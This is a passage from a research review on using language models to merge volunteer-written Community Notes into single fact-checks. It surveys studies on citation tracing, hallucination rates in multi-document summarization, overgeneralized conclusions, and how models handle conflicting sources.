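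Grouping brings the largest gains. For facts that appeared in two or more articles, CAMS found 64% of the supporting sources with grouping and 31% without it, while Attribute First found 38%. CAMS also reported both sides of 61% of the conflicts in the news stories, compared with 22% for Attribute First. All of these tests used English news articles, which are longer and tidier than volunteers' notes.

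CAMS costs about eight times as much as a single request to a model and adds 65 seconds per summary. But it cut the time people took to check a claim from 31 seconds to 9, so checking about three claims saves as much time as CAMS adds. Volunteers on X take hours to write notes, so another minute would hardly matter there.

### Citing participants' statements

Jigsaw, an incubator within Google, has used traceable summaries in a real consultation. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, proposed ideas for the area's future and voted on one another's ideas more than a million times, according to Jigsaw's *How to use Google AI to Understand Large-Scale Conversation*. Local leaders then received a report built with Jigsaw's Sensemaker tools.

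Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation* describes a process in which a model sorts the statements into topics. For the sections on common ground and differences of opinion, a program picks statements by their votes alone and ignores any with fewer than 20 votes. The model then summarizes these statements and cites each one it used. A reader who hovers over a citation sees the participant's exact words and the vote counts.

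The votes let a reader distinguish one person's idea from a popular one, which a citation alone can't do. But the documentation describes these citations only for those two sections. The model writes the overview from its own earlier summaries, so a claim there has been rewritten at least twice. A mistake in an early summary could reach the overview with no direct link back to what a participant wrote, and many readers probably read no further.

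In a newer version, the model first extracts quotations from participants, then summarizes them by opinion, by topic and overall. Readers can browse them beside the summaries. By default, the quotations that score highest for qualities such as reasoning and curiosity come first, which favors articulate participants. Jigsaw presents the code as a proof of concept and doesn't actively maintain it.

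### Adding citations afterwards

Another method is to write the summary first and look for its sources later. This works on any text, including existing Supernotes. Usually a program searches the sources for the passage that best matches each summary sentence. Other tools use signals inside the model, such as its attention patterns, according to *C²-Cite* (2026).

A search of this kind finds a passage that resembles the sentence, which may not be the passage it came from. It also tends to stop after finding one passage. Guan tested this by running CAMS without identifiers and adding the citations at the end. The citations were only slightly less precise (79% against 84%), but 11% of sentences had none, and the rest cited fewer passages each. Guan concludes that citing first provides the guarantee, and that the accuracy comes from working with claims.

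Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, instead recommend adding citations after writing for most high-stakes uses, because those methods found more of the correct sources than methods that cite while writing. However, they compared systems that differed in many ways besides the order of the steps, and nearly all the systems ran on a small model from 2024. Guan changed only the order, so Guan's result is better evidence about the effect of order. Neither study is about short notes written by volunteers.

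Citations added later needn't appear in the text, which is an advantage in a crowded format. In *LAQuer* (2025), by several of the Attribute First researchers, a reader selects a phrase and the system finds the source text for it. This requires many calls to a model and works less well for facts that the summary has reworded to stand alone.

### Fitting sources into 280 characters

The medical-debt note shows how much space it takes to trace each claim to its source. In the version below, A, B and C stand for the three volunteers in order, and each letter would link to that volunteer's note.

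> Biden lacks authority to cancel medical debt (A, B). The Supreme Court ruled on a previous attempt to cancel student loans (A). Biden is already president; reelection changes nothing (B). His administration plans to ban medical debt from credit reports (C).

| Version | Characters, excluding links |
|---|---|
| The three original notes in full | 366 |
| The Supernote | 232 |
| The Supernote with markers added | 247 |
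| The rewrite above | 257 |

The markers take up only 19 characters of the rewrite, and there is room to restore the second volunteer's point about reelection. Without that point, the rewrite would be 197 characters long including the markers, which is shorter than the Supernote. The Supernote's extra characters come from "unilaterally", "as indicated by" and "However", which no volunteer wrote.

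The rewrite's main drawback is that it is harder to read. It consists of four flat statements and doesn't explain why a ruling on student loans matters to someone with a hospital bill. A writer could add "which suggests", but that link would need a source too, and the first volunteer only hinted at it. Raters may well prefer the Supernote because of the words that are hardest to trace to a source.

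The count also depends on leaving out links, as De and colleagues do. The NPR and ABC addresses alone come to about 200 characters. The Supernotes filter would also have to change, because it rejects any link that wasn't in the original notes, including a link to the notes themselves.

Markers are useless to a reader who can't open them, for example in a screenshot. Attribution in words survives that:

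> Two volunteers say Biden lacks authority to cancel medical debt. One cites a Supreme Court ruling on student loans, and the other says Biden is already president and reelection changes nothing. A third says Biden's administration plans to ban medical debt from credit reports.

This takes 265 characters and makes clear that only two people denied the authority. It also reads like a report of a conversation, and a reader who wants to know whether the post is true may find that evasive.

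These three notes were short. If each volunteer had used all 280 characters, the model would have had to cut two-thirds of the material before adding any markers. Meta allows 500 characters, enough for the three medical-debt notes in full. X could get the same benefit by listing the original notes behind a button, which wouldn't use any of the text's characters.

A marker could point to particular words in a note or to the whole note. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, found that models citing long documents did worst when they had to cite very small pieces, such as single sentences, and usually did best with blocks of four to eight sentences. A sentence often needs its context to make sense. For example, "He does not have the power to do this" is unclear without the post. A Community Note is rarely longer than a few sentences, so citing the whole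 note keeps the context and takes only seconds to check.

### Credit for the volunteers

On X, contributors earn "writing impact" when a note they wrote is rated helpful and displayed. De and colleagues think this credit for a Supernote should be shared among the people whose notes went into it, partly as a reminder that the system is meant to enhance human work, not replace it. They don't propose a formula for dividing it.

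The Supernotes system couldn't reliably apply a rule for dividing credit. It records which notes it gave the model, but the model may have ignored some. Marking which notes support each claim would help. In the rewrite above, A and B each support two claims and C supports one. But counting claims would give B, who cited a joke address, as much credit as A, who cited NPR. C would get the least, despite being the only one to mention the credit-report plan. Counting claims would also reward volunteers for splitting one point into several. Equal shares would be simpler, but they would encourage people to add a trivial note whenever they expected a merge.

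Credit matters because contributors are unpaid. Li and colleagues worry that contributors will lose their sense of ownership, and perhaps their motivation, if models write most of the notes. Merging notes could ease this problem by sharing credit with many people who now get none, since Augenstein and colleagues report that only 20% of contributors have ever written a note that reached consensus. It could also make the problem worse, because a volunteer whose note would eventually have succeeded alone would have to split the credit.

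Putting a volunteer's name or marker on a sentence also makes that person answerable for its wording. If the Supernote's first sentence carried the marker A, it would attribute the word "unilaterally" to the first volunteer, and with it a concession that volunteer never made. Volunteers would need a chance to reject the new wording before it was published under their names, and waiting for their replies would take some of the time merging was meant to save.

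## How often merged summaries add claims no source made

How often models add claims determines whether volunteers can approve merged wording at a glance or somebody has to compare each note with its sources. Researchers don't yet know the rate for short corrections, because the main tests use longer material such as news articles, reports and conversations. On that material, failure rates for models from 2025 and 2026 range from about 3% to 71%, depending on the model and on what the researchers counted as a failure.

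### From two documents to ten

In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) tested whether more sources lead to more errors. They gave models sets of two, three, four, five or ten documents and asked for everything in them on one subtopic. The five models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2 72B) are old now, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the design is still useful.

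The documents came from SummHay, a collection of 500 news articles and 500 conversations. Its makers planned a list of facts, or "insights", and had GPT-4o write the documents around them. One insight is that the retailer Foot Locker wants about 40% of its revenue to come from brands other than Nike by 2026. Each insight appears in at least six documents, and the makers recorded which ones, so Belem and colleagues knew in advance what a good summary should contain. They sampled 500 sets of documents at each size, for news and for conversations.

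The models answered in bullet points, with one insight per bullet. GPT-4o-mini compared the bullets with the list of relevant insights and counted a bullet as hallucinated if it didn't match any of them, even partially. By this measure, average hallucination rates ranged from 20% to 45% for news and from 52% to 75% for conversations.

The 75% can include accurate bullets, because a bullet could also fail if it concerned another subtopic, repeated an earlier bullet or was too general. Belem and colleagues read more than 700 bullets by hand, all from summaries of two documents, and judged the models "fairly faithful" to their sources. In news, fabrications (statements that the documents contradicted or didn't support) made up 0% to 9% of each model's errors, and subtler distortions, such as overgeneralized findings, made up another 9% to 37%. On the ordinary news task, GPT-4o made 55 errors,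 of which none were fabrications and about 22% were distortions. So even if 45% of its bullets failed, only about 10% of all its bullets would have misreported a document.

The scoring also penalized merging itself, because it matched each bullet to a single insight. When Belem and colleagues looked for bullets that had failed unfairly, most of those they found combined two broad ideas.

Belem and colleagues report that going from two documents to ten changed the error rate by no more than about five percentage points for most models, though Gemini 1.5 Flash got worse by up to ten. Given more material, models mostly left more of it out. A breakdown in the appendix shows GPT-4o's failures on conversations falling from about 71% of bullets to 56%, but this is probably an effect of the scoring. Sets of ten conversations contained about six relevant insights, while sets of two contained only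 two, so a model that wrote six bullets for a set of two would fail on at least four of them, however accurate they were.

When Belem and colleagues asked models only for insights that at least two documents shared, hallucination rates rose by about 10 percentage points for news and 4 for conversations. Most of the errors in the hand-checked news summaries were insights that only one document contained. In a merged fact-check, the same mistake would make one volunteer's claim look like something several had said.

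Errors were also more common toward the end of a summary. The first few bullets were an exception, because models often opened with a broad remark that matched no insight. GPT-4o and Gemini also tended to end with a "takeaway". A correction of two or three sentences has less room for such padding, which is some reason to expect fewer additions. But cutting summaries short didn't help much. Keeping only GPT-4o's first five bullets on news raised its overall score by 2.5 points but lowered coverage by 4.7 points.

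In a final test, Belem and colleagues asked about a subtopic that fitted the general theme but didn't appear in any of the documents. The prompt told the models to write "No insights found" in such cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway up to 79% of the time, and GPT-4o up to 44%. Llama 3.1, the best of the five, still did so on 29% of the news sets. Most models did worse as the number of documents grew. The summaries may have contained accurate but irrelevant material rather than invented claims. Even so, a model that does this would be a poor choice for reporting what a group thinks about a question that nobody in the group addressed.

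### Newer models

The closest thing to an update is *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, in which Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. One of the five tasks was to merge several news articles about the same event, with instructions not to add information. Four automatic methods split each summary into claims and checked them against the articles. Averaged over the four methods, the models scored between 0.74 and 0.76, so the checkers found no support for about a quarter of the claims.

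That estimate of how much the models added is probably too high. The human-written summaries scored only 0.82 under the same checkers, and a checker that misses the supporting line in a long set of articles will mark a supported claim as unsupported. Comparing the models with people is more informative than the absolute scores. Five strong models from 2026 did somewhat worse than people at a task close to merging notes.

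Most current leaderboards test an easier task, summarizing a single source. Vectara, which sells hallucination detection tools, has models summarize more than 7,700 articles and uses its own detection model to judge each summary as a whole. *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*, from late 2025, reports hallucination rates of 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the lowest, and 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%.

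Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, asked models for long answers based on a document or a set of reviews. Two judge models marked an answer as failing if it contained even one claim without support in the prompt, or if it was too vague to be useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 74.2% of its answers passing. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports a hallucination rate of 6.7% for the same model on another leaderboard, FaithJudge. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) says that FaithJudge covers question answering and turning data into text as well as summarization.

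| Test | Sources per summary or answer | What fails | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belem and colleagues, news | 2 to 10 articles | A bullet that matches no relevant insight | 20–45% of bullets |
| Liu and colleagues, merged news | Several articles | A claim that the articles don't support | 24–26% of claims |
| Vectara | 1 article | A summary that the detector rejects | 3.3% for the best model, 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro |
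| Cheng and colleagues | 1 document or a set of reviews | An answer with any unsupported claim, or an evasive one | 26–71% of answers |
| *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* | Varies by task | A response that the judge rejects | 6–21% of responses |

Newer models are not reliably better. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-5 passed 69.6% of the time, far above GPT-4.1's 45.6%, but the later GPT-5.1 passed only 50.0%. Gemini 3 Pro, at 69.0%, also scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Vectara's leaderboard, a small, cheap model beat several that reason at length before answering. Vectara doesn't explain why. One possibility is that reasoning models draw more conclusions of their own, which Vectara's prompt forbids ("Do not infer").

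None of these newer tests varies the number of sources, so it remains unclear whether current models' error rates stay nearly flat as sources are added, as Belem and colleagues found. Length does seem to matter. Vectara found higher error rates for longer articles. When Liu and colleagues had models write news reports from scientific papers, people outscored the models on faithfulness by 0.26 points on a five-point scale for the shortest third of papers and by 0.57 for the longest third. Three Community Notes are far shorter than any of these inputs, so length should rarely be a problem when a model merges them.

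### How a model comes to add a claim

Merging can introduce unsupported claims in several ways, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose a post claims that a town's tap water has poisoned thousands of people. One volunteer replies that the town told residents on May 3 to boil their water because a pipe had burst. Another writes that the hospital had treated 12 people for stomach illness by May 6. A third writes that the health department has counted nine cases.

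A model might merge these into "The burst pipe made 12 people ill." None of the volunteers said that the pipe caused the illness. The model added that link between the two facts, which is called a bridging inference. The inference is plausible and might be right, but the merged sentence also presents part of the post's claim as true, which no volunteer did.

Evaluators can miss such links. *Averaging Bias* (2026) includes a strict prompt for judging summaries sentence by sentence, in which any unsupported inference makes a sentence unfaithful. An evaluator using this prompt would catch "made 12 people ill". But under the same prompt, "only factual content matters", and a sentence that is only a connective, such as "In summary", is acceptable. The evaluator could easily accept "A pipe burst, and so the hospital treated 12 people" by treating "and so" as a matter of style.

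Models can also mix up people, organizations or dates. For example, a model might write "The hospital told residents on May 6 to boil their water" when the advice came from one note and the hospital and date came from another. Current models still make this kind of mistake with a single source. Liu and colleagues asked the five models to write an abstract for the researchers' own paper, which none of the models could have seen in training. GPT-5.4 wrote that Claude had the smallest gap to human summaries, but in the paper, GPT had the smallest gap.

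Merging numbers can produce a different error. If the hospital reports 12 patients and the department reports nine cases, a summary that says "Twenty-one people fell ill" may count the same nine people twice. "About ten people" matches neither note. Belem and colleagues' test can't show how often models do this with conflicting figures, because the SummHay documents never contradict one another. Volunteers' notes may often conflict, especially during breaking news, when counts change by the hour.

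Finally, a model can insert something it learned in training. "Boiling water kills E. coli" is true, but no volunteer mentioned E. coli, and readers would probably assume the hospital had found it if the sentence appeared beside a link to the hospital's statement. In the abstract test, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that Liu and colleagues had measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, a very common statistic, but they had used Krippendorff's alpha. The model seems to have filled in what papers of this kind usually contain.

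Claims that models add from background knowledge may be getting harder to spot. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a paper on medical notes, describes older models as making things up outright and modern ones as tending toward plausible statements that nobody can verify. A volunteer checking a merged note for obvious nonsense would miss these statements.

### People add claims too

The best-known evidence in favor of models is *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (Pu, Gao and Wan, 2023), in which annotators looked for hallucinated sentences in summaries of 50 sets of news articles. They found 62 in the human-written summaries and five in GPT-4's.

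But Pu and colleagues used existing human summaries. They gathered recent examples in the same way as Multi-News, an older dataset that pairs digests by editors at the news site Newser with the articles the digests link to. Because editors write to tell readers the story, they may include useful facts that they remember from earlier coverage or look up, even if the linked articles lack them. GPT-4 had only the articles to work from.

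Much of the gap comes from such additions. They made up 73% of the human errors, and Pu and colleagues counted them as errors whether or not they were true. In one example from their single-article test, a person wrote that a woman's death at a Disneyland parking structure was the second in three months, but the source had only "several months". The writer may have invented the number or known when the earlier death happened.

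Even without these additions, the human summaries have about 17 errors that conflict with the articles, compared with three for GPT-4. Length could explain some of that gap, because Pu and colleagues counted sentences with errors without reporting how many sentences each side wrote. The comparison fairly describes how far published digests stray from the articles they link to, but it is a poor test of how well people merge sources when asked to add nothing.

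Liu and colleagues came closer to such a test. They paid 81 people to write new summaries from the same instructions the models received, without AI tools and with up to two hours for each summary. Raters who didn't know who had written each summary then scored them. On merged news, the new human summaries scored 0.38 points higher than the average model on a five-point faithfulness scale, while the dataset's original human summaries scored 0.32 points higher. Raters still found the models' text slightly more coherent.

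Models scored higher than people in 2023, but people score higher here, even though the models are three years newer. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 24 new summaries of merged news. The human texts also differed between the two comparisons, which is probably a large part of the reason for the reversal. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that checking summaries against the sources alone penalizes people for adding true context. That fits their science task, where the human score fell below the models' when checkers could use only the original paper and recovered once they could search the web. It doesn't fit merged news, where people scored higher even when only the articles counted.

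Neither study has a baseline that suits Community Notes. Liu and colleagues' writers had passed a qualification test and had two hours. A volunteer who quickly merged three strangers' notes might well add more unsupported claims than the people in either study, or than a model.

### Why the rates differ so much

The reported error rate depends most on whether researchers count claims or whole answers. If 3% of a model's claims are unsupported, the errors fall at random, and each answer contains ten claims, about 26% of the answers will include at least one error. This probably explains some of the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate under Cheng and colleagues' one-strike rule and the error rate a reader would notice sentence by sentence. It can't explain the model's much lower failure rate on FaithJudge, which also judges whole responses, so the judges and tasks must matter too.

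Error rates also depend on how finely a study splits text into claims. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), six models split articles into factual claims. GPT-4o found 22 claims per article on average and Gemma-27b found 14. If the counts differed as much for summaries, one unsupported claim would give an error rate of 4.5% in a study using GPT-4o and 7% in a study using Gemma-27b.

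The rate also depends on how strictly additions are judged, as the disputed ones in the medical-debt note showed, and on the material being summarized. Vectara's rates rose sharply when it switched to longer, harder test articles and revised its prompt. Instructions have a smaller effect. Human-written summaries beat the models' on faithfulness 68% of the time when Liu and colleagues used detailed instructions, 74% when they used a single sentence, and 64% when the models reviewed and corrected their own drafts. These differences come from 120 examples, so they may be partly chance.

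The range of possible error rates is too wide to be useful for short corrections. A merged note of two sentences might contain six claims. If 3% of claims are unsupported, about 17% of such notes would contain at least one. At the 24% rate that the checkers reported for GPT-5.4 on merged news, about 81% would.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could take 400 real posts with at least three proposed notes each, and have several current models and some experienced volunteers merge the notes under the same instructions and 280-character limit. Annotators who didn't know who or what wrote each merged note would then compare every claim in it with each original note, treating words like "because" and "however" as claims. They would record whether the claim appears in one note, follows only from several notes together, comes from outside the notes, or contradicts a note. Reporting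 these categories separately would let readers apply their own standard for what counts as an added claim.

The models should also rewrite a single note from each post. If they add as much to one note as to three, the additions come from rewriting rather than merging. For posts with more notes, the researchers could start with two and add the rest one at a time to see whether additions grow with the number of sources. The researchers should check both the first drafts and the versions that a Supernote-style scoring system selects, in case drafts with neat but unsupported links get higher predicted votes. If the true rate is around 10% of notes, 400 posts would be enough to estimate each model's rate to within about three percentage points.

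## What happens to caveats and disagreements

A merged note can mislead readers even if it contains no invented facts. The model may drop a condition, state a claim with more certainty than its source did, turn a finding about some people into one about everyone, or report only one side of a disagreement. These errors are hard to spot because the note omits the words readers would need to notice them.

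### One spray, three notes

Suppose a post recommends a nasal spray for the whole family's colds, and three volunteers respond:

> A: In a trial of 400 adults, the spray shortened colds by about a day.
>
> B: A trial in children found no benefit.
>
> C: One small study was inconclusive about whether the spray works.

A model could merge these notes in many ways. Here are four:

| Merged sentence | Characters | What it loses |
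|---|---|---|
| The spray shortens colds. | 25 | The limit to adults, the result in children, the inconclusive study, the size of the benefit, and the fact that the benefit comes from one trial |
| Studies of the spray have had mixed results. | 44 | Who benefited, who didn't, and by how much |
| The spray shortened colds in adults but not in children. | 56 | The inconclusive study, the size of the benefit, and the fact that each result comes from one trial |
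| The spray shortened adults' colds by about a day in one trial, a trial in children found no benefit, and a small study was inconclusive. | 136 | The number of adults |

The sentence "The spray shortens colds" does the most harm, because parents who see it under the post will think the volunteers agree that the spray helps children, when the only evidence about children suggests otherwise. A lenient checker might still accept the sentence because note A reports shorter colds.

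"Mixed results" sounds more careful and contains nothing false, but it omits the most useful fact, that the good result came from adults and the disappointing one from children. Notes A and B may not conflict at all, and an adult with a cold would learn more from note A alone than from the summary.

The version that ends "in adults but not in children" keeps that distinction. Without note C, though, readers will be a little more confident in the adult result than they should be. They may also conclude that the spray doesn't work in children, although a trial that is too small can miss a real benefit.

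The longest version keeps nearly everything and still uses less than half of X's 280-character limit. Adding "in adults" to the shortest version would take only ten characters.

### From some people to everyone

The most detailed evidence on how often models broaden claims comes from a study of science summaries. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by 10 models with the original 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without a number or limit ("parental warmth is protective"), put a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

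Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of those abstracts had one, first with a plain request and then with a prompt that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

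For the last three models, subtracting the original 20 leaves an excess of 26 to 73 percentage points, which is the study's headline range. Asking for accuracy made those three models worse, and across the whole study it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test that explanation. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, did help. At zero, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7.

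People did better at the same task. Peters and Chin-Yee also collected summaries that experts had written of the 100 full articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, and these were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. Because this is a ratio of odds, the difference in frequency is smaller. If 30% of the human summaries had a broad conclusion, for example, about 68% of the models' would. The human writers were specialists addressing other specialists, so a university press office might have done worse.

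The headline figures include both serious and trivial changes. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of one kind of irregular heartbeat, and a model wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" such heartbeats. Peters and Chin-Yee count this as an overgeneralization, but many readers would call it ordinary summary prose. Another abstract reported that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients, leaving out the doses, the time limit and the comparison with a placebo.

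Many of the broad claims also contained words like "may" or "suggests", so a summary can keep an author's hedge and still widen the scope of the claim. For example, "The spray may shorten colds" is cautious, but it covers children even if the study tested only adults.

The newest models in this test date from early 2025, so the rates are probably out of date. Two later papers offer possible reasons why the tendency might persist. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated broad scientific conclusions more highly than laypeople did, and suggests that models overestimate how credible such conclusions are. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words in machine-learning abstracts fell by 22.8% after language models came into use. Changes in researchers' own habits may have contributed to that fall, but models trained on those abstracts will still have fewer examples of hedging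 in their training data.

Peters and Chin-Yee tested only single texts. Merging could make the problem worse, because one broad subject can cover several narrow ones. If one note is about nurses and another about teachers, a model with limited space may write "workers". A volunteer's note is also often already a summary of a study, and if the volunteer left out a limit, a faithful merge will too. But a second note can include the limit that the first one lacks, as note B does for the spray. Only a test on real sets of notes could show which effect is larger.

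### Following the balance of the sources

A model that merges many opinions also has to convey how they divide. In *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023) tested this with film reviews, where the right balance is easy to calculate. They used a program to measure how positive each summary was and compared this with the share of critics who had liked the film. GPT-4's summaries accounted for 81% of the variation in critics' scores, compared with 70% for summaries by staff at the review site Rotten Tomatoes. Most older models did worse than the staff.

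DeYoung and colleagues then took films with mixed reviews and deleted the positive reviews a tenth at a time, then did the same with the negative ones. A good summary should have shifted gradually with the reviews, but the models' summaries tended to jump between praise and criticism, and changed only after a large change in the reviews. GPT-4's figure fell from 81% to 46%.

A similar test on medical trials removed those whose absence would flip the overall result. GPT-4's summaries matched the new result 53% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The measurement was poor, however, because the program that read each summary's verdict agreed with the statistics only 69% of the time even on summaries written by human reviewers.

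The order of the sources also mattered, though it shouldn't. DeYoung and colleagues shuffled each set of inputs 100 times, and this changed some models' conclusions about whether a treatment worked. GPT-4, which they tested on fewer shuffles to save money, was steadier than most.

More recent evidence suggests a smaller effect. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one in favor of abortion rights, one against and one neutral. The model wrote a neutral overview for each of the six possible orders of each set. Its overviews were closer in meaning to whichever article came first, but order explained only 4% to 7% of the variation in similarity and had no significant effect on shared wording or on an entailment score. Order seems to have changed the overviews' emphasis more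 than their conclusions. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) also cites earlier findings of low position bias in models that reason before answering.

DeYoung and colleagues propose generating several summaries and keeping the one whose balance best matches the sources, or publishing nothing if none comes close. This method improved the older models' results considerably but hardly changed GPT-4's. Supernotes already chooses among many candidates, so a check on balance would be easy to add.

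But averaging suits film reviews better than facts, because two mistaken notes shouldn't outweigh one correct note. In the nasal spray example, averaging a benefit, no benefit and an unclear result gives "mixed results", the phrase that hid the difference between adults and children.

### Weighing medical evidence

Medical reviewers give more weight to large, careful trials, and they may call an effect uncertain even if every study reports a benefit. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could do the same. They took 284 questions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, a respected nonprofit, and gave 24 models the studies behind each answer. The models had to decide whether a treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or made no difference, or whether the evidence was uncertain or insufficient.

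The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions. Models did worst when the reviewers had judged the effect uncertain, because the models tended to pick a definite answer instead. A model that does this would probably drop note C or merge it into the positive result.

DeepSeek V3 matched the reviewers' answer 92% of the time when every study, read alone, supported that answer, and 41% of the time when none did. Polzak and colleagues interpret this as a lack of skepticism about weak studies. That is plausible, but they used DeepSeek V3 itself to classify which answer each study supported, so some of the gap may come from the model misreading individual studies.

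In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) had models write the conclusions of 81 published meta-analyses, which are studies that pool earlier results. Working from abstracts, the best model scored 3.17 out of 5 for agreement with the published conclusions. When Ha and colleagues reversed the factual claims in every abstract, the models wrote coherent but false conclusions, and their scores fell to about 1. This is the correct behavior for a model meant to report what its sources contain, though Ha and colleagues treat it as a failure to reject misinformation. It also shows that faithfulness gives little protection against bad sources.

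In the newest study, *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on 3,602 questions with two to four abstracts each. Reviewers had confirmed whether each set of abstracts agreed, seemed to conflict only because the studies covered different conditions, actually conflicted, or didn't answer the question. In one seeming conflict, a form of cholesterol had different effects on muscle cells from the aorta and on a type of white blood cell.

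Models tended to underestimate conflict. On average they classified 29.7% of the seeming conflicts as agreement, the same mistake as in "The spray shortens colds". They also classified 34.9% of the real conflicts as seeming ones. A merged note with this second mistake could explain away a real dispute with a reason the sources don't support, such as patients' ages. GPT-6.1 Terra did best overall, sorting 79% of the questions correctly. It ran with its reasoning switched off, so it might do better in ordinary use.

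### Reporting one side of a dispute

News articles about the same event also differ, and models have often omitted the differences. In *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023) built a test called DiverseSumm from 245 news stories with ten articles each. GPT-4 covered less than 40% of the information that varied between articles. The test samples only a little of that information, since 78% of the stories have three or fewer questions, according to *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (2025). In Guan's 2026 experiments, the ordinary model still failed to report both sides of most conflicts.

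A summary can leave out a disagreement and still score well on faithfulness. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gave models web pages for 458 search queries. For 115 of the queries, the pages contained conflicting opinions or research findings, and the researchers wanted the models to describe the debate neutrally. With a plain prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode did so only 36.2% of the time. When it failed, it presented a single viewpoint or leaned heavily toward one. Yet across the whole test, the pages supported about 96% of its factual sentences.

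*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) explains how both results can hold. Most faithfulness scores treat the sources as one pool, so a claim passes if any source supports it, even if another contradicts it. *ConflictScore* instead checks each claim against each source separately. In three-paragraph reports that GPT-5.4-Mini wrote from conflicting web pages, about 51% of the claims had at least one page supporting them and at least one contradicting them.

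That figure overstates the problem, because the method penalizes fair reports of a dispute. It splits "One study found a benefit, while another found none" into two claims and may count each as contradicted by the other study. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. It matters for merged notes because attributing each finding is often the best way to report a disagreement.

Researchers also disagree about what a model should do with a real conflict. Cattan and colleagues want a neutral account when experts or studies disagree, while Zhang and colleagues want the model to commit to the better-supported conclusion and mention opposing findings as limitations. By the latter standard, models matched the reviewers on only 4% to 34% of real conflicts, even when told the conflict was real. In 69% of the failures, the model did not favor any conclusion, and Cattan and colleagues might have accepted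 many of those answers.

For merged notes, the neutral approach is more faithful because three volunteers who wrote separately haven't ranked one another's evidence. But if one note cites a randomized trial and another a preliminary lab study, "studies disagree" misleadingly makes the two sound equally strong. The model could avoid this without taking a side by naming the kind of study behind each finding, if the notes mention it.

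*Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) found that specialists valued summaries of controversial topics that included warnings such as "it is too premature to draw any definitive conclusion". They also valued judgments, some of which had no reference. A useful caveat can therefore come from the expert writing the summary instead of the sources. A model that merges volunteers' claims faithfully can't add a caveat that no volunteer made.

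### When brevity is an excuse

Every summary leaves something out, so not every omission is an error. A reasonable test is whether restoring the missing words would lead some likely reader to a different conclusion about the post.

In the nasal spray summary, restoring the number of adults would change almost nobody's mind. Restoring the inconclusive study would make readers slightly less confident. Restoring "by about a day" might persuade some people that the spray isn't worth buying, and restoring the result in children would reverse the conclusion for parents. How much an omission matters also depends on the post. A model could drop note B with little harm under an advertisement aimed only at adults.

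Some summaries keep a conclusion but omit the reasons for it. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of models on court cases, describes a summary that correctly reported that a contract was void but left out the Supreme Court's rebuttal of the lower court. The rebuttal is the important part for a lawyer who wants to apply the ruling, though someone who only wants the outcome doesn't need it. The Supernote about medical debt similarly left out that Biden was already president.

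The evidence doesn't suggest that lack of space is the main cause. The *Journal Watch* writers condensed the same articles as the models but kept the limits on the findings far more often, and GPT-5.4-Mini still made one-sided claims when it had three paragraphs. Extra length may still help somewhat. DeYoung and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 matched the critics so well partly because its summaries were about four times as long as the human ones. None of these studies varied the allowed length while holding everything else fixed.

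General instructions have done little. Liu and colleagues told GPT-5.4-Mini to hedge and acknowledge conflicts, and the share of disputed claims fell from 51.3% to 50.4%. Stricter rules brought it to 50.2%, though the flaw in the measure may hide some improvement. Polzak and colleagues asked models to consider each study's design and quality, but the models still weren't skeptical enough.

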